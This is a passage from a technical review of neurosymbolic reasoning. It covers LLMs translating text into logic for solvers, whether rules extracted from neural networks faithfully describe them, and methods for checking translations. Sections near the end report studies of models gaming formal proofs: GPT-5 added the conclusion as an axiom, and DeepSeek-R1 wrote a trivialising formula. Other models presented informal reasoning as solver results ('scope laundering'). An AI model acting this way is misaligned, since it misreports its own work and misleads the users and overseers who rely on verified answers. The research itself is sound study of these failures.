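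Some facts depend on the user, for example whether the user or a partner was born before 6 April 1935. When the solver reaches one of these, the system prompts the user for it. If the user doesn't know, the system runs the query with the fact true and again with the fact false. It returns the result if both runs give the same one and otherwise reports that it needs more information.

Gann and Gertz tested the system on 8,276 cases from ShARC, a set of questions about British government rules, with a language model playing the user. The system gave the right response in 61.1% of cases. The same language model without Prolog, which could also ask follow-up questions, was right in 42.8% of cases, or 64.1% when it received all the user's information at the start. The system's advantage was greatest where the correct response was that information was missing. It recognised 61% of those cases,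 while the version without Prolog recognised 19%.

*eXa-LM* (Frydman, 2026) attaches sentences instead of passages. GPT-4o first rewrites a text in a restricted form of French with simple sentences and explicit if-then rules. A conventional program, without a language model, then translates the result into Prolog, with each atom attached to the sentence it came from. A user who has learned that a Twingo drives slowly can ask "Why?", and the system lists the premises: a Twingo is a car, it does not go fast, and a car that does not go fast drives slowly. Comparing an atom with its sentence can expose an error. In one of the paper's examples, John Doe travels to Marseille in the sentence but to Lyon in the atom, presumably through a slip in the manuscript. This comparison would miss an error in GPT-4o's rewriting, because the attached sentence comes from the rewritten text and would contain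 the same error.

On FOLIO, a benchmark of logic problems written by experts, Frydman reports 92.9% accuracy, 5.5 points above the best competing system. Frydman counted "uncertain" as "false", which reduces the possible answers from three to two.

A link to a source is only as reliable as the method that made it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes compliance rules from legal texts and cites a section for each one. A program checks that the cited section exists and attaches a direct quotation. If the citation is missing or invalid, the system picks a source by embedding similarity, so the rule may point to a passage that resembles the rule but is not its source.

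Gann and Gertz measured accuracy and running time, and Frydman compared accuracy, but neither experiment tested whether people find errors faster with the proofs than without them. The closest evidence comes from older work on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. In *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019) planted faults in ontologies and had trained students look for them. Students whose debugger asked them questions, much as Shapiro's does, worked more efficiently and no less effectively than students whose debugger relied on test cases, but they often answered the questions wrongly.

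That experiment compared two debugging tools, so it does not measure the value of seeing a proof. An earlier study that Rodler and colleagues review came closer by giving people the minimal sets of axioms behind a faulty inference. The results suggested that this help was essential for finding the fault, but with twelve participants the study could not establish statistical significance. In all this work people wrote the formulas, and a neural translator may make different mistakes.

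The evidence that language models can use such feedback is better. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and checks whether it follows from explicit premises. When a check fails, the model receives the formulas and the errors and revises its reasoning. This raised the rate of verified correct answers by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The gain shows that the checks can guide a model's repairs, but not that a person could use them to make the same repairs.

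### Whether the answer depends on the proof

All of these debugging methods assume that the proof produced the answer. If a language model writes the final answer, the proof may have played no part in producing it. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has a language model write a proof tree and a verdict of true, false or uncertain in a single output. A program checks that every premise cited in the tree exists and that the tree contains no circular reasoning. These checks do not establish that the steps are valid or that the verdict follows from them, and the model could have determined the verdict before writing the proof. The system therefore treats the verdict as provisional, and later stages can revise it. A milder version of this problem arises when a solver computes the result and a language model turns it into a reply, since the model could base the reply on the original question instead of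 the solver's result.

One can test this by changing the proof's premises and checking whether the answer changes. In Ana's case, the tester deletes a line from the knowledge base, runs the solver again, and gives the language model the new proof or the report of failure. The solver has to determine the expected reply, because some deletions should not change it. Deleting only F3 from the original six lines leaves Ana entitled to leave as Leo's parent, while deleting only F1 ends her entitlement. If the model answers "yes" in both cases, its reply does not depend on the proof. The tester should leave the question and the source text unchanged. If the text still states that Ana is an employee and the model keeps granting her leave, the model is answering from the text.

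A solver's own answer passes this test by construction. Gann and Gertz in effect build the test into their system by running a query with an unknown fact set first to true and then to false. Their results also show that an answer can depend on its premises and still be wrong. In 31% of the cases where the right answer was "yes", the system reported that it needed more information. Gann and Gertz suspect that the language model had written unnecessary conditions into the rules, so that the answer depended on facts that should not have mattered.

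## Whether rules extracted from a trained network describe what it does

Rules extracted from a trained network did not produce its answers, unlike the rules in a solver's proof trace. Suppose a company trains a network on its old leave records, and an extraction program prints R2, "carer(X, Y) implies guardian(X, Y)". The rule is easy to read, but the network may not follow it, and may instead classify carers as guardians only if they live with the child.

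Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, found that researchers had largely overlooked whether rules extracted from a trained model describe what it does. Researchers often claimed without justification that the rules "approximate" or "explain" the model, and usually judged the rules only by reading them.

### Sound, complete and faithful rule sets

The extracted rules are usually in Datalog, a language of if-then rules like R1 to R3. A *dataset* D is a finite set of facts. Let P(D) be the facts that one application of the rules in program P derives from D, and let M(D) be the facts that model M predicts from D. Tena Cucala and colleagues define three properties:

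- P is *sound* for M if P(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D.
- P is *complete* for M if M(D) ⊆ P(D) for every dataset D.
- P is *faithful* to M if it is both sound and complete, so that P(D) = M(D) for every dataset D.

An unsound program derives facts that the model does not predict, and an incomplete one leaves some of the model's predictions unexplained. The words "every dataset" matter because people read the rules partly to predict what the model will do with new data. All three properties compare the rules with the model, not the world, so a sound rule can be false if the model makes the same mistake.

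### How Neural LP counts matches

Neural LP, which dates from 2017, learns chains of conditions such as

vouches(X, Y) and vouches(Y, Z) imply trusts(X, Z).

A *match* is a choice of values for the variables that makes every condition a fact in the dataset. Training gives each possible rule r a weight w(r), obtained by multiplying learned numbers. To score a fact such as trusts(ana, mia), the model adds a rule's weight once for every match that connects Ana to Mia:

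score = Σ w(r) × n(r),

where n(r) is the number of such matches and the sum covers all the rules. The model predicts the fact if the score is above a cut-off. The counts come from Neural LP's table multiplication: multiplying the "vouches" table by itself gives the number of two-step paths between each pair of people.

Tena Cucala and colleagues construct a model in which the rule has weight 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.75. To illustrate their example with invented names, suppose the first dataset contains vouches(ana, ben) and vouches(ben, mia). The rule matches once, through Ben, so the score is 0.5 and the model predicts nothing. The second dataset contains these facts plus vouches(ana, omar) and vouches(omar, mia). The rule now matches twice, so the score is 1.0 and the model predicts trusts(ana, mia).

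No Datalog program is faithful to this model. A Datalog rule fires if its conditions match at least once, and further matches make no difference. A faithful program would have to derive trusts(ana, mia) from the second dataset. We can assume that the program doesn't mention Omar, since a finite program cannot mention every name and he can be given a new one if necessary. Replacing "omar" with "ben" throughout the second dataset turns its four facts into the two facts of the first. The derivation still works, because the rules do not mention Omar and cannot require him and Ben to be different people. The program would therefore also derive trusts(ana, mia) from the first dataset, where the model does not predict it, so the program would be unsound and not faithful after all.

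### How much the extracted rules explain

Neural LP's extraction program prints each rule whose weight is above a threshold, which can differ from the model's cut-off. At a threshold of 0.4, it would print the vouching rule, which is unsound because a single match makes it fire. At 0.75, it would print nothing, and the prediction from the second dataset would have no explanation.

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the rules are sound whenever the extraction threshold is at least as high as the cut-off. One match of a printed rule is then enough for the model to predict the fact, and other matches cannot lower the score because no weight is negative. A threshold of zero makes the rules complete, because every predicted fact then has at least one printed rule that derives it, but some of the printed rules may be unsound. For the model in the vouching example, no threshold makes the rules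 both sound and complete.

The researchers then measured how incomplete the sound rules were. They trained Neural LP to predict missing facts on twelve datasets, four from each of three benchmarks: FB15K-237, based on Freebase; NELL-995, whose facts a program gathered from the web; and WN18RR, which covers relations between word meanings. With the extraction threshold equal to the cut-off, the rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions on FB15K-237 and NELL-995, and typically 5% to 30% on WN18RR. At a cut-off of 0.5, the rules derived 0.0% of the predictions on all twelve datasets.

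The figures are low because a rule's weight in these models was a product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. Few rules could reach a cut-off much above 0.01 with a single match. Most predictions therefore came from adding up contributions that were each too small to put a rule on the printed list.

### Replacing sums with maxima

Tena Cucala and colleagues repaired the model by replacing every sum with a maximum. A fact's score is then the highest weight among the matching rules, however many matches there are. In the second vouching dataset, the score is max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, and the model no longer predicts that Ana trusts Mia. The model now predicts a fact exactly when a rule with a weight above the cut-off matches, so printing all such rules gives a faithful program.

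The repaired model, max-Neural-LP, was more accurate than the original on nine of the twelve datasets and less accurate on three, even though it cannot combine several pieces of weak evidence. The largest drop was from 46.0% to 17.0%, on one of the WN18RR datasets. Tena Cucala and colleagues consider the two models comparable, but the original was a weak baseline. The test used equal numbers of true and false facts, so random guessing would score 50%, and both models scored below that on all four WN18RR datasets.

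### The cost of counting in DRUM

DRUM, published in 2019, builds on Neural LP. It adds up the results of several sub-models and can use a relation in either direction. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, describe a DRUM model that diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. Each patient adds 1 to the score, and the cut-off is 1.5. No Datalog program is faithful to this model either, but one rule is enough if rules may also require two variables to have different values:

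contact(X, Z₁) and diagnose(Z₁, Y) and contact(X, Z₂) and diagnose(Z₂, Y) and Z₁ ≠ Z₂ imply diagnose(X, Y).

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that extracts a faithful program of such rules from any DRUM model. The program is finite because counting can stop once one rule has enough matches to pass the cut-off, so a third patient makes no difference in the flu example.

The algorithm needs so much computation because it tries every combination of counts for the different rules. With ten relations, each usable in both directions, there are 20 possible rule bodies with one condition and 400 with two. Even if each of these 420 bodies could only have a count of 0 or 1, the algorithm would have to try 2⁴²⁰ combinations, a number with 127 digits.

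Wang and colleagues therefore offer alternatives that need less computation. One algorithm extracts rules that are sound on any dataset and derive all of the model's predictions on a particular one. It took less than three minutes on every benchmark they tried. If the data change, however, the model may make new predictions that none of the extracted rules derive.

Another option is to replace DRUM's sums with maxima, which makes faithful extraction fast but restricts what the model can learn. The simplest version, MMDRUM, cannot express the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there, because this rule needs two relations between the same person and country. MMDRUM's F1 score was within two points of DRUM's on seven of the eight datasets from FB15K-237 and NELL-995, but on the eighth it was 31.9, compared with 85.4 for DRUM. On WN18RR it was 6 to 14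 points lower than DRUM's. The rules extracted from the original DRUM model by its usual method derived less than 7% of the model's predictions, so they did not describe it faithfully.

### A network with no sound rules

In Neural LP and DRUM, a new fact can never lower a prediction's score. R-GCN, a graph neural network, can have negative weights, so a new fact can lower a score enough to remove the prediction.

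Suppose a simplified network gives an employee who is a carer a score of 1 for leave, subtracts 0.1 for each teammate who is away, and grants leave at 0.5 or above. If six teammates are away, the score is 0.4 and the network refuses leave, so the rule "employee(X) and carer(X, Y) imply may_take_leave(X)" is unsound. Adding conditions to the rule does not help. A Datalog rule cannot require that facts be missing from the dataset, so one can always add more teammates who are away until the score falls below 0.5.

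In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested whether R-GCNs have sound Datalog rules by looking for patterns of extra facts that could lower a prediction's score without limit. If such a pattern exists for a predicate, no Datalog rule that concludes with that predicate is sound. They found one for every predicate in every R-GCN they trained in the standard way, so these models had no sound Datalog rules. Some of the training data came from rules as simple as "r(X, Y) implies s(X, Y)", and on one such dataset the model's accuracy was 99.66%. High test accuracy evidently does not show that a network has learned the rules behind the data.

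However, soundness is a demanding standard. An R-GCN could agree with a rule on all realistic data and still fail the test, because a dataset that breaks the rule may need far more facts than any real one contains. Morris and colleagues plan to study relaxed definitions of soundness.

They also trained networks while setting negative weights to zero after every training step. On one dataset built from simple rules, all of those rules became sound and accuracy hardly changed, at 98.75% compared with 98.87%. When some of the rules behind the data had exceptions, such as "r(X, Y) and not s(Y, Z) imply t(X, Y)", accuracy fell from 89.0% to 66.9%, and only 52% of the rules without exceptions were sound. A network without negative weights cannot learn that an extra fact should cancel a conclusion.

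### Checking rules exactly

If a network has no negative weights, a program can check a rule by running the network on a few tiny datasets. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) provided the basis for this method. To check R1, "parent(X, Y) implies guardian(X, Y)", the program runs the network on a dataset containing only parent(a, b), and then on one containing only parent(a, a), because X and Y may stand for the same person. If the network predicts guardian(a, b) from the first and guardian(a, a) from the second, R1 is sound. Any dataset on which R1 fires contains a copy of one of these facts, and additional facts cannot remove the prediction.

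In 2025, *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* extended the check to networks that predict a link by applying a learned scoring function to the vectors of two constants. For some classes of these networks, it also shows how to extract a complete faithful program. On datasets built from known rules, removing negative weights typically lowered accuracy by about 5%, and around half of the known rules were sound for the resulting models. On standard benchmarks, accuracy often rose, in one case from 58.8% to 91%.

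A model can have many sound rules and still predict poorly. In the same experiments, 176,836 of the 186,592 possible rules with two conditions were sound for one model, because it predicted nearly everything. It found all the true facts in the test, but only about 52% of its predictions were correct.

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, also from 2025, considers networks that average over a constant's neighbours. It proves that some of these networks have no faithful program, even in full first-order logic. One such network predicts that a constant has a property if at least half of its neighbours have it, a condition that first-order logic cannot express.

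A sound rule can still explain a single prediction by describing the surrounding facts in detail. On the university benchmark LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 if the program first looked for a simpler rule. Some of the simpler rules exposed mistakes. For example, one network had learned that everything is a publication, because publications in LUBM have no incoming links. The proof of soundness makes this rule useful for debugging, because it shows that the mistake came from the network rather than the extraction.

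### Measuring agreement instead

Extracted rules are harder to check exactly for networks without such restrictions. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that exact checking is co-NP-hard for networks with ReLU, a common activation function, if the rules can contain conditions built from linear inequalities, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Researchers therefore often measure *fidelity*, the share of test cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer.

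*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies this approach to language models that judge whether content is harmful. The extracted rules matched one judge's decisions in 71% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, while rules from an earlier method matched in 34% to 71%. Both methods produce readable rules, so the difference in how well they describe the judge only becomes clear when agreement is measured.

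*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) combines exact and measured explanations. The model it studies classifies each document by the words in it and in the documents linked to it, using a formula simple enough to analyse exactly. For each document, a program goes through the words present one at a time and discards a word if the remaining ones still guarantee the same class. The words left at the end are enough to guarantee the class, and no smaller subset of them is. The guarantee covers only the removal of other words, so adding new ones could still change the class.

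The program then trains decision trees on these sets to obtain general rules. These rules lose the guarantee, and Cavalcante and Rocha report only their fidelity, which was up to 30.2% higher than that of an earlier method, LogicXGNN. The rules' conditions refer to the word sets and not directly to the documents, so someone must run the model to find a new document's set before applying a rule to it.

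Fidelity is weaker evidence than a proof because it depends on the test cases. If the company's records never show more than three teammates away at once, the simple rule about carers could have perfect fidelity on those records and still disagree with the network when six people are away. Average agreement can also be high even if the rules and the network disagree in the cases that matter most. A refused employee wants to know whether the rules match the network in her case, and she can't learn that from 98% agreement overall.

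The first premise of the argument for logical forms was that the system computes its answer from the formulas. Extracted rules can be readable and still fail this premise, and they are no evidence of what the network does unless a proof or a measurement backs them. Even a faithful program guarantees only the same predictions, since the network may reach them by other steps. That is enough for an audit, because an inspector who checks a faithful program against the law has covered every decision the network can make. The company could also discard the network and run the faithful program instead. The system would then compute its answers from the formulas, and deleting a rule would change the system itself, not just a description of it.

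## Translating sentences into logic, and what is lost or added

A solver that receives only formulas satisfies the first premise. It cannot check the second, that the formulas mean the same thing as the text, because only the translator receives the text.

Two systems from 2023 established this design. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, has a language model write a problem as a program for one of several solvers, and returns any error messages to the model so it can try again. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, has a language model translate the problem into first-order logic for the theorem prover Prover9. It samples several translations from one model and takes a majority vote over the prover's answers.

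### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose the company's records contain the sentence "A manager approved every request", and r1 and r2 are requests. Someone asks whether the same manager approved both. The translator first chooses symbols, here manager(Y), request(X) and approved(Y, X). It then writes a formula for each sentence and one for the question:

∃Y ( manager(Y) ∧ approved(Y, r1) ∧ approved(Y, r2) ).

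A parser checks the formulas for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. The solver then returns "true" if it can prove the question's formula, "false" if it can prove its negation, and "uncertain" if it can prove neither.

The sentence about the manager has two readings. On one reading, a single manager approved everything:

∃Y ( manager(Y) ∧ ∀X (request(X) → approved(Y, X)) ).

On the other, every request had some manager's approval, perhaps from different managers:

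∀X ( request(X) → ∃Y (manager(Y) ∧ approved(Y, X)) ).

The two formulas use the same symbols but differ in *scope*, the part of a formula that a quantifier governs. Clark and Katz cite experimental work that treats "A girl saw every boy" as ambiguous in the same way.

The solver accepts either formula and reasons correctly from each. The single-manager formula asserts that a certain manager exists, so the solver applies the inner rule for that manager to r1 and r2 and answers "true". From the other formula it answers "uncertain", because that formula holds whether Ivy approved both requests or Ivy approved only r1 and Sam only r2. In the second case no manager approved both, so neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. Nothing in either run shows that the sentence had another reading.

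The single-manager formula implies the other one, but not vice versa. Wrongly choosing the single-manager formula therefore lets the system draw conclusions that the text doesn't support, while the opposite mistake only makes it miss conclusions that the text does support. The choice can also change from run to run. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) found that a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with ∃ in one run and ∀ in another.

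Many sentences can reasonably be translated into more than one formula. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked parts of two collections that pair sentences with formulas. It found several defensible translations for 17.8% of the entries it checked in FOLIO, whose formulas experts wrote, and for 51% in MALLS, which GPT-4 generated.

Even an unambiguous sentence can be translated into logic using different symbols. In a survey of the field, Brunello and colleagues translate "Every student passed some exam" once with a relation between students and exams and once with a single predicate, passed_some_exam(X). Both translations can be faithful if each symbol is defined, but the single predicate cannot record which exam a student passed.

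### Kinds of error

A translator can also write a formula that fits no reading of the text. The leave policy can illustrate the main ways in which a translation fails:

| Failure | Source sentence | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped content | "Employees who are carers may take leave." | carer(X, Y) → may_take_leave(X) | Carers who do not work for the company get leave |
| Invented axiom | None | grandparent(X, Y) → guardian(X, Y) | Employees get leave as grandparents, which the policy never mentions |
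| Wrong predicate | "Omar looks after Mia's dog." | carer(omar, mia) | Omar gets leave for looking after a dog |
| Wrong scope | "Not every employee is a manager." | ∀X (employee(X) → ¬manager(X)) | The solver concludes that no employee is a manager |
| Unstated background knowledge | "Ben is Mia's father." | father(ben, mia) | R1 does not apply, because no rule makes fathers parents |

A translation can lose content as small as one word. Frydman describes a question about whether a man called Harry is "neither kind nor a CEO", which GPT-4o rewrote to ask whether he is kind or a CEO, dropping the negation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* also notes that models may leave parts of a statement unformalised. Small differences in predicate names cause errors too. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes a translator that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another,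 which the solver treats as unrelated symbols.

Only the row about Ben has a faithful formula. It lacks the rule that fathers are parents, which a human reader supplies without noticing. Frydman attributes more than half of eXa-LM's errors on FOLIO to missing information of this sort. One problem, for example, lacked the premise that a "sitcom series" is a "show". A translator could add the missing rule, but the rule would not come from the text, and the next one it added might be false.

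Parsers catch only errors of form. A wrong quantifier or predicate still gives a well-formed formula, so standard parsers and theorem provers cannot detect it (*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, 2026). *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviews 145 rejected translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and classes 132 of them as real translation errors. Many were crude errors of meaning, such as tautologies.

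People make these mistakes too. Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries they checked, and about three quarters of the wrong formulas were well formed but had the wrong meaning. These errors distorted measurements of language models. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three models they tested, matched the original formulas in 50.9% of cases and the corrected ones in 74.2%, or 82.7% when ambiguous sentences were excluded. None of the three is a frontier model, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes.

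### Valid proofs and right answers from wrong formulas

A proof is *valid* if every step follows by the rules of inference. If the premises of a valid proof are true, its conclusion must be true too, wherever the premises came from.

A right answer is also weak evidence of a faithful translation, because an error may not affect the question being asked. With the rule in the table that omits the employment condition, the solver still correctly grants Ana leave. The error shows only when a carer from outside the company applies. Two errors can also cancel out, for example if the translator wrongly negates both a premise and an identical conclusion. A translator that dropped every premise would still correctly answer about a third of the 203 FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues used, because the solver would answer "uncertain", which is correct for 34% of them.

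Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries they checked, but the answers that a solver derived from FOLIO's original formulas differed from the recorded answers in only 18% of cases. Most research evaluates translations by the final answer, which can make them look more faithful than they are.

Kim and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer, "true", and a valid proof, but wrote a wrong formula. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at the event there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model's written reasoning even included the remark that this interpretation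 would make the theorem trivial.

### When one model writes the formulas and the proof

The Olympic example comes from an experiment on whether language models exploit the fact that a proof can be valid even when its formulas are unfaithful to the original sentences. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced, 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from another benchmark, Multi-LogiEval. Each model had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove the conclusion or its negation. The researchers define *formalization gaming* as unfaithful translation that makes possible a proof that faithful formulas would not have allowed, whether or not the model intends it.

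In one set of tests, models wrote the formulas and the proof in a single pass. In some runs, the researchers told them which answer to prove, testing each problem once with "true" and once with "false". If the premises are consistent, faithful formulas can prove at most one of these answers, so proving both would expose a mistranslation. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they could choose the answer and gave a definite one, they were right in 94% to 98% of cases. The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming.

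In another set, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 additions analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch such additions by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but its errors were already in the first stage, as in the Olympic example, so comparing the stages does not reveal them.

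The reassuring result for single-pass runs depends partly on Claude Opus 4.5's judgments of whether the formulas were faithful. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found six in which it had missed an error, and others in which it had rejected a formula logically equivalent to the correct one. In one problem about "a design by Max", DeepSeek-R1 used a predicate for designs that Max adores, and Claude did not flag the error.

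The judge also classed the formulas as faithful in 95 of 124 cases where a single-pass run proved a wrong answer. A valid proof from faithful formulas should give the right answer, so these 95 cases suggest that the reference answer was faulty, the theorem did not match the reported answer, or the judge missed further errors. All 50 hand-checked cases came from runs that had already raised a warning, so they do not show how often the judge misses mistranslations when the answer is right.

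### Invented assumptions in contracts

Legal text makes it harder to separate background knowledge from invention. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. A system must decide whether a clause entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers first relabelled existing examples by strict logic, which changed 89 of them from entailed or contradicted to open.

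One clause in a confidentiality agreement allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may not use the information for purposes the agreement does not state, a reader must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, which is easy to overlook. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether a clause entailed a hypothesis or left it open.

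Five language models then translated the clauses and hypotheses into formulas for the solver Z3. Wang and colleagues prompted them to write out the assumptions that belong to a contract's context, and the models added some that had no basis in the text. In one example, the clause only required the parties to return materials on request, but the translation included axioms about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement. Wang and colleagues do not count these unsupported assumptions, which their prompt partly encouraged.

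Wang and colleagues measured how often models misreport what a solver would find. They told each model to classify the formulas by running the solver, then ran Z3 on the same formulas. The models often reported an entailment or a contradiction where Z3 found neither. The researchers call this *scope laundering*, because the model presents informal reasoning as a solver's result. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding Qwen's invalid inputs lowers its rate to 28.6%. The researchers inferred the behaviour from these mismatches, so they did not count cases in which a model skipped the solver but guessed its result.

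Despite this, all five models were more accurate when they classified the formulas themselves than when Z3 did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.0%, compared with 74.5% when Z3 classified the formulas. The solver often left a hypothesis undecided because the formulas lacked an assumption, which the models supplied. A designer who cares only about accuracy would therefore drop the solver, and the system would no longer compute its answer from the formulas.

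### Requiring several translations to agree

Amazon offers a commercial system that acts on a translation only when other translations confirm it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports detailed results.

The system checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. A language model first translates the policy, passage by passage, into rules and variables, and describes each variable in ordinary language. The system merges variables with similar embeddings. People can then read the rules in structured English, run test questions and correct mistakes. The company stores the corrected rules and uses them for every later question. In a system that retranslates the whole text for each query, a correction to a formula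 would last for only one query.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is that the visitor has at least $50 and C is that the park allows entry. A solver compares the translations by their logical content and calculates a confidence score:

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations that entail P → C and do not entail ¬P) / (number of translations).

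The condition about ¬P excludes translations that entail P → C only because they rule P out. By default, the system requires a score of 3/3. It then approves the answer if the policy and P together entail C.

In one example, a senior visitor asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season ticket, and the chatbot says no. All three translations agree with one another, but the solver finds that the visitor could pay about $35.34 by buying discounted credits. The system therefore does not approve the answer and shows this scenario as the reason.

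In logic, a sound system proves only what follows from its premises. An and colleagues use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

Amazon's system judged 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. Ten were wrong approvals, so soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A cautious system can score well on this measure, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. Amazon's system approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It did not approve 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. Approving 179 answers at random would have produced about 59 wrong approvals and a soundness of 96.5%, so the system is much better than chance, but by less than a reader might assume from the 99.4%.

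With one translation instead of three, the system approved 317 valid answers and 27 invalid ones. Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but also blocked 148 correct ones. LINC was even more cautious on the same test. It approved one invalid answer and only 6.6% of the valid ones, and it could not formalise the text in 696 cases. An and colleagues accept losing valid approvals because the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person, while a wrong approval could mislead a customer about a refund.

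Nobody had corrected the policies in that test by hand. In a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy. One problem was a general rule that passengers who do not take a flight that operated get no refund. The translator had missed exceptions in another section, such as the one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. After the corrections, the share of valid answers that the system approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the study used only 62 test cases, and the team had run some of them while making the corrections.

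### Testing formulas on examples

Semantic Self-Verification, a 2025 method, tests formulas on concrete cases. Raza and Milic-Frayling illustrate it in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* with a problem from a law-school admissions test. One condition is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A translator might use the wrong quantifier and require only that there is some type they do not both repair.

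To test the formula, the language model writes one example that satisfies the sentence, such as Stacy repairing radios and Yolanda repairing televisions, and one that violates it, such as both repairing televisions. The solver checks that the formula permits the first example and rules out the second. The wrong formula fails because it permits both to repair televisions as long as there is another type of machine that they do not both repair. The system then gives the failed example to the model to guide a correction.

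With GPT-4, the formulas passed every test in 21.7% of the law-school problems, 25.0% of the FOLIO problems and 75.2% of the problems in ProofWriter, a set of synthetic rule puzzles. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the benchmarks, the answers to all these verified problems were right. The system also answers the other problems but marks those answers as unverified. An unfaithful formula can still produce a right answer, so these results do not prove that all the verified formulas were faithful. Examples also cannot settle an ambiguity. If the model takes "A manager approved every request" to mean that a single manager approved them all, it will probably write examples that fit the same reading.

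### Grammars and controlled languages

Clark and Katz check translations with a parser and a solver instead of asking a language model to judge them. Their system, FOL-Proof, parses a sentence with a hand-built grammar of English and derives a formula for each reading that it can handle. It accepts a translation if the solver proves it equivalent to one of these formulas. When every sentence in a problem had to pass, the system answered 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, all correctly. These benchmarks use simple, regular sentences, and FOL-Proof needs its own conversion rules for each kind of text. It also accepts either reading of an ambiguous sentence, so a person would still have to decide which formula about the manager matches what the company meant.

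A common alternative is to have a language model translate the formula back into English and then into logic again, and check whether the result is equivalent to the original. This is a weak test, because an accurate description of a wrong formula leads back to the same wrong formula. Clark and Katz tried it on ProofWriter formulas in which they planted a single error, and it rejected only 22.0% of them.

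A *controlled language* avoids many ambiguities by restricting the grammar. Attempto Controlled English is an older example, and eXa-LM's restricted French is a recent one. A conventional program translates the controlled language into logic, so the same sentence always gets the same formula. Chanin and Hunter's prover also uses an intermediate form between text and logic, a graph notation called Abstract Meaning Representation.

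The restricted grammar cannot express some meanings. eXa-LM does not support nested quantifiers, so it cannot represent either reading of the sentence about the manager. GPT-4o still has to rewrite the original text, and it lost the negation in the question about Harry during this step. However, someone who cannot read logic can compare the rewritten sentences with the originals. The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. In one of Frydman's comparisons, GPT-4o reasoning in ordinary language scored 91.85% on FOLIO, two problems behind eXa-LM out of about 180.

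### Errors that translations share

Agreement among translators is good evidence that a formula is right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three translators gets 10% of sentences wrong. If their errors are independent, all three mistranslate only 0.1% of sentences (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and even then their formulas may differ. If misleading phrases cause the same mistakes in all three, they could agree on a wrong formula for as many as 10% of sentences. Someone who sees only that the formulas agree can't tell whether the errors are independent or shared.

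LINC draws all its translations from one model, which makes shared errors likely. It also compares the prover's answers rather than the formulas, so different wrong translations can form a majority if they lead to the same answer. Amazon's system uses several models and compares the formulas, but all three translations rely on the same stored policy. If that policy contains a wrong rule, agreement about the chatbot's answer does not correct it. Either a shared mistranslation or a faulty policy could explain the ten wrong approvals that occurred despite unanimous agreement.

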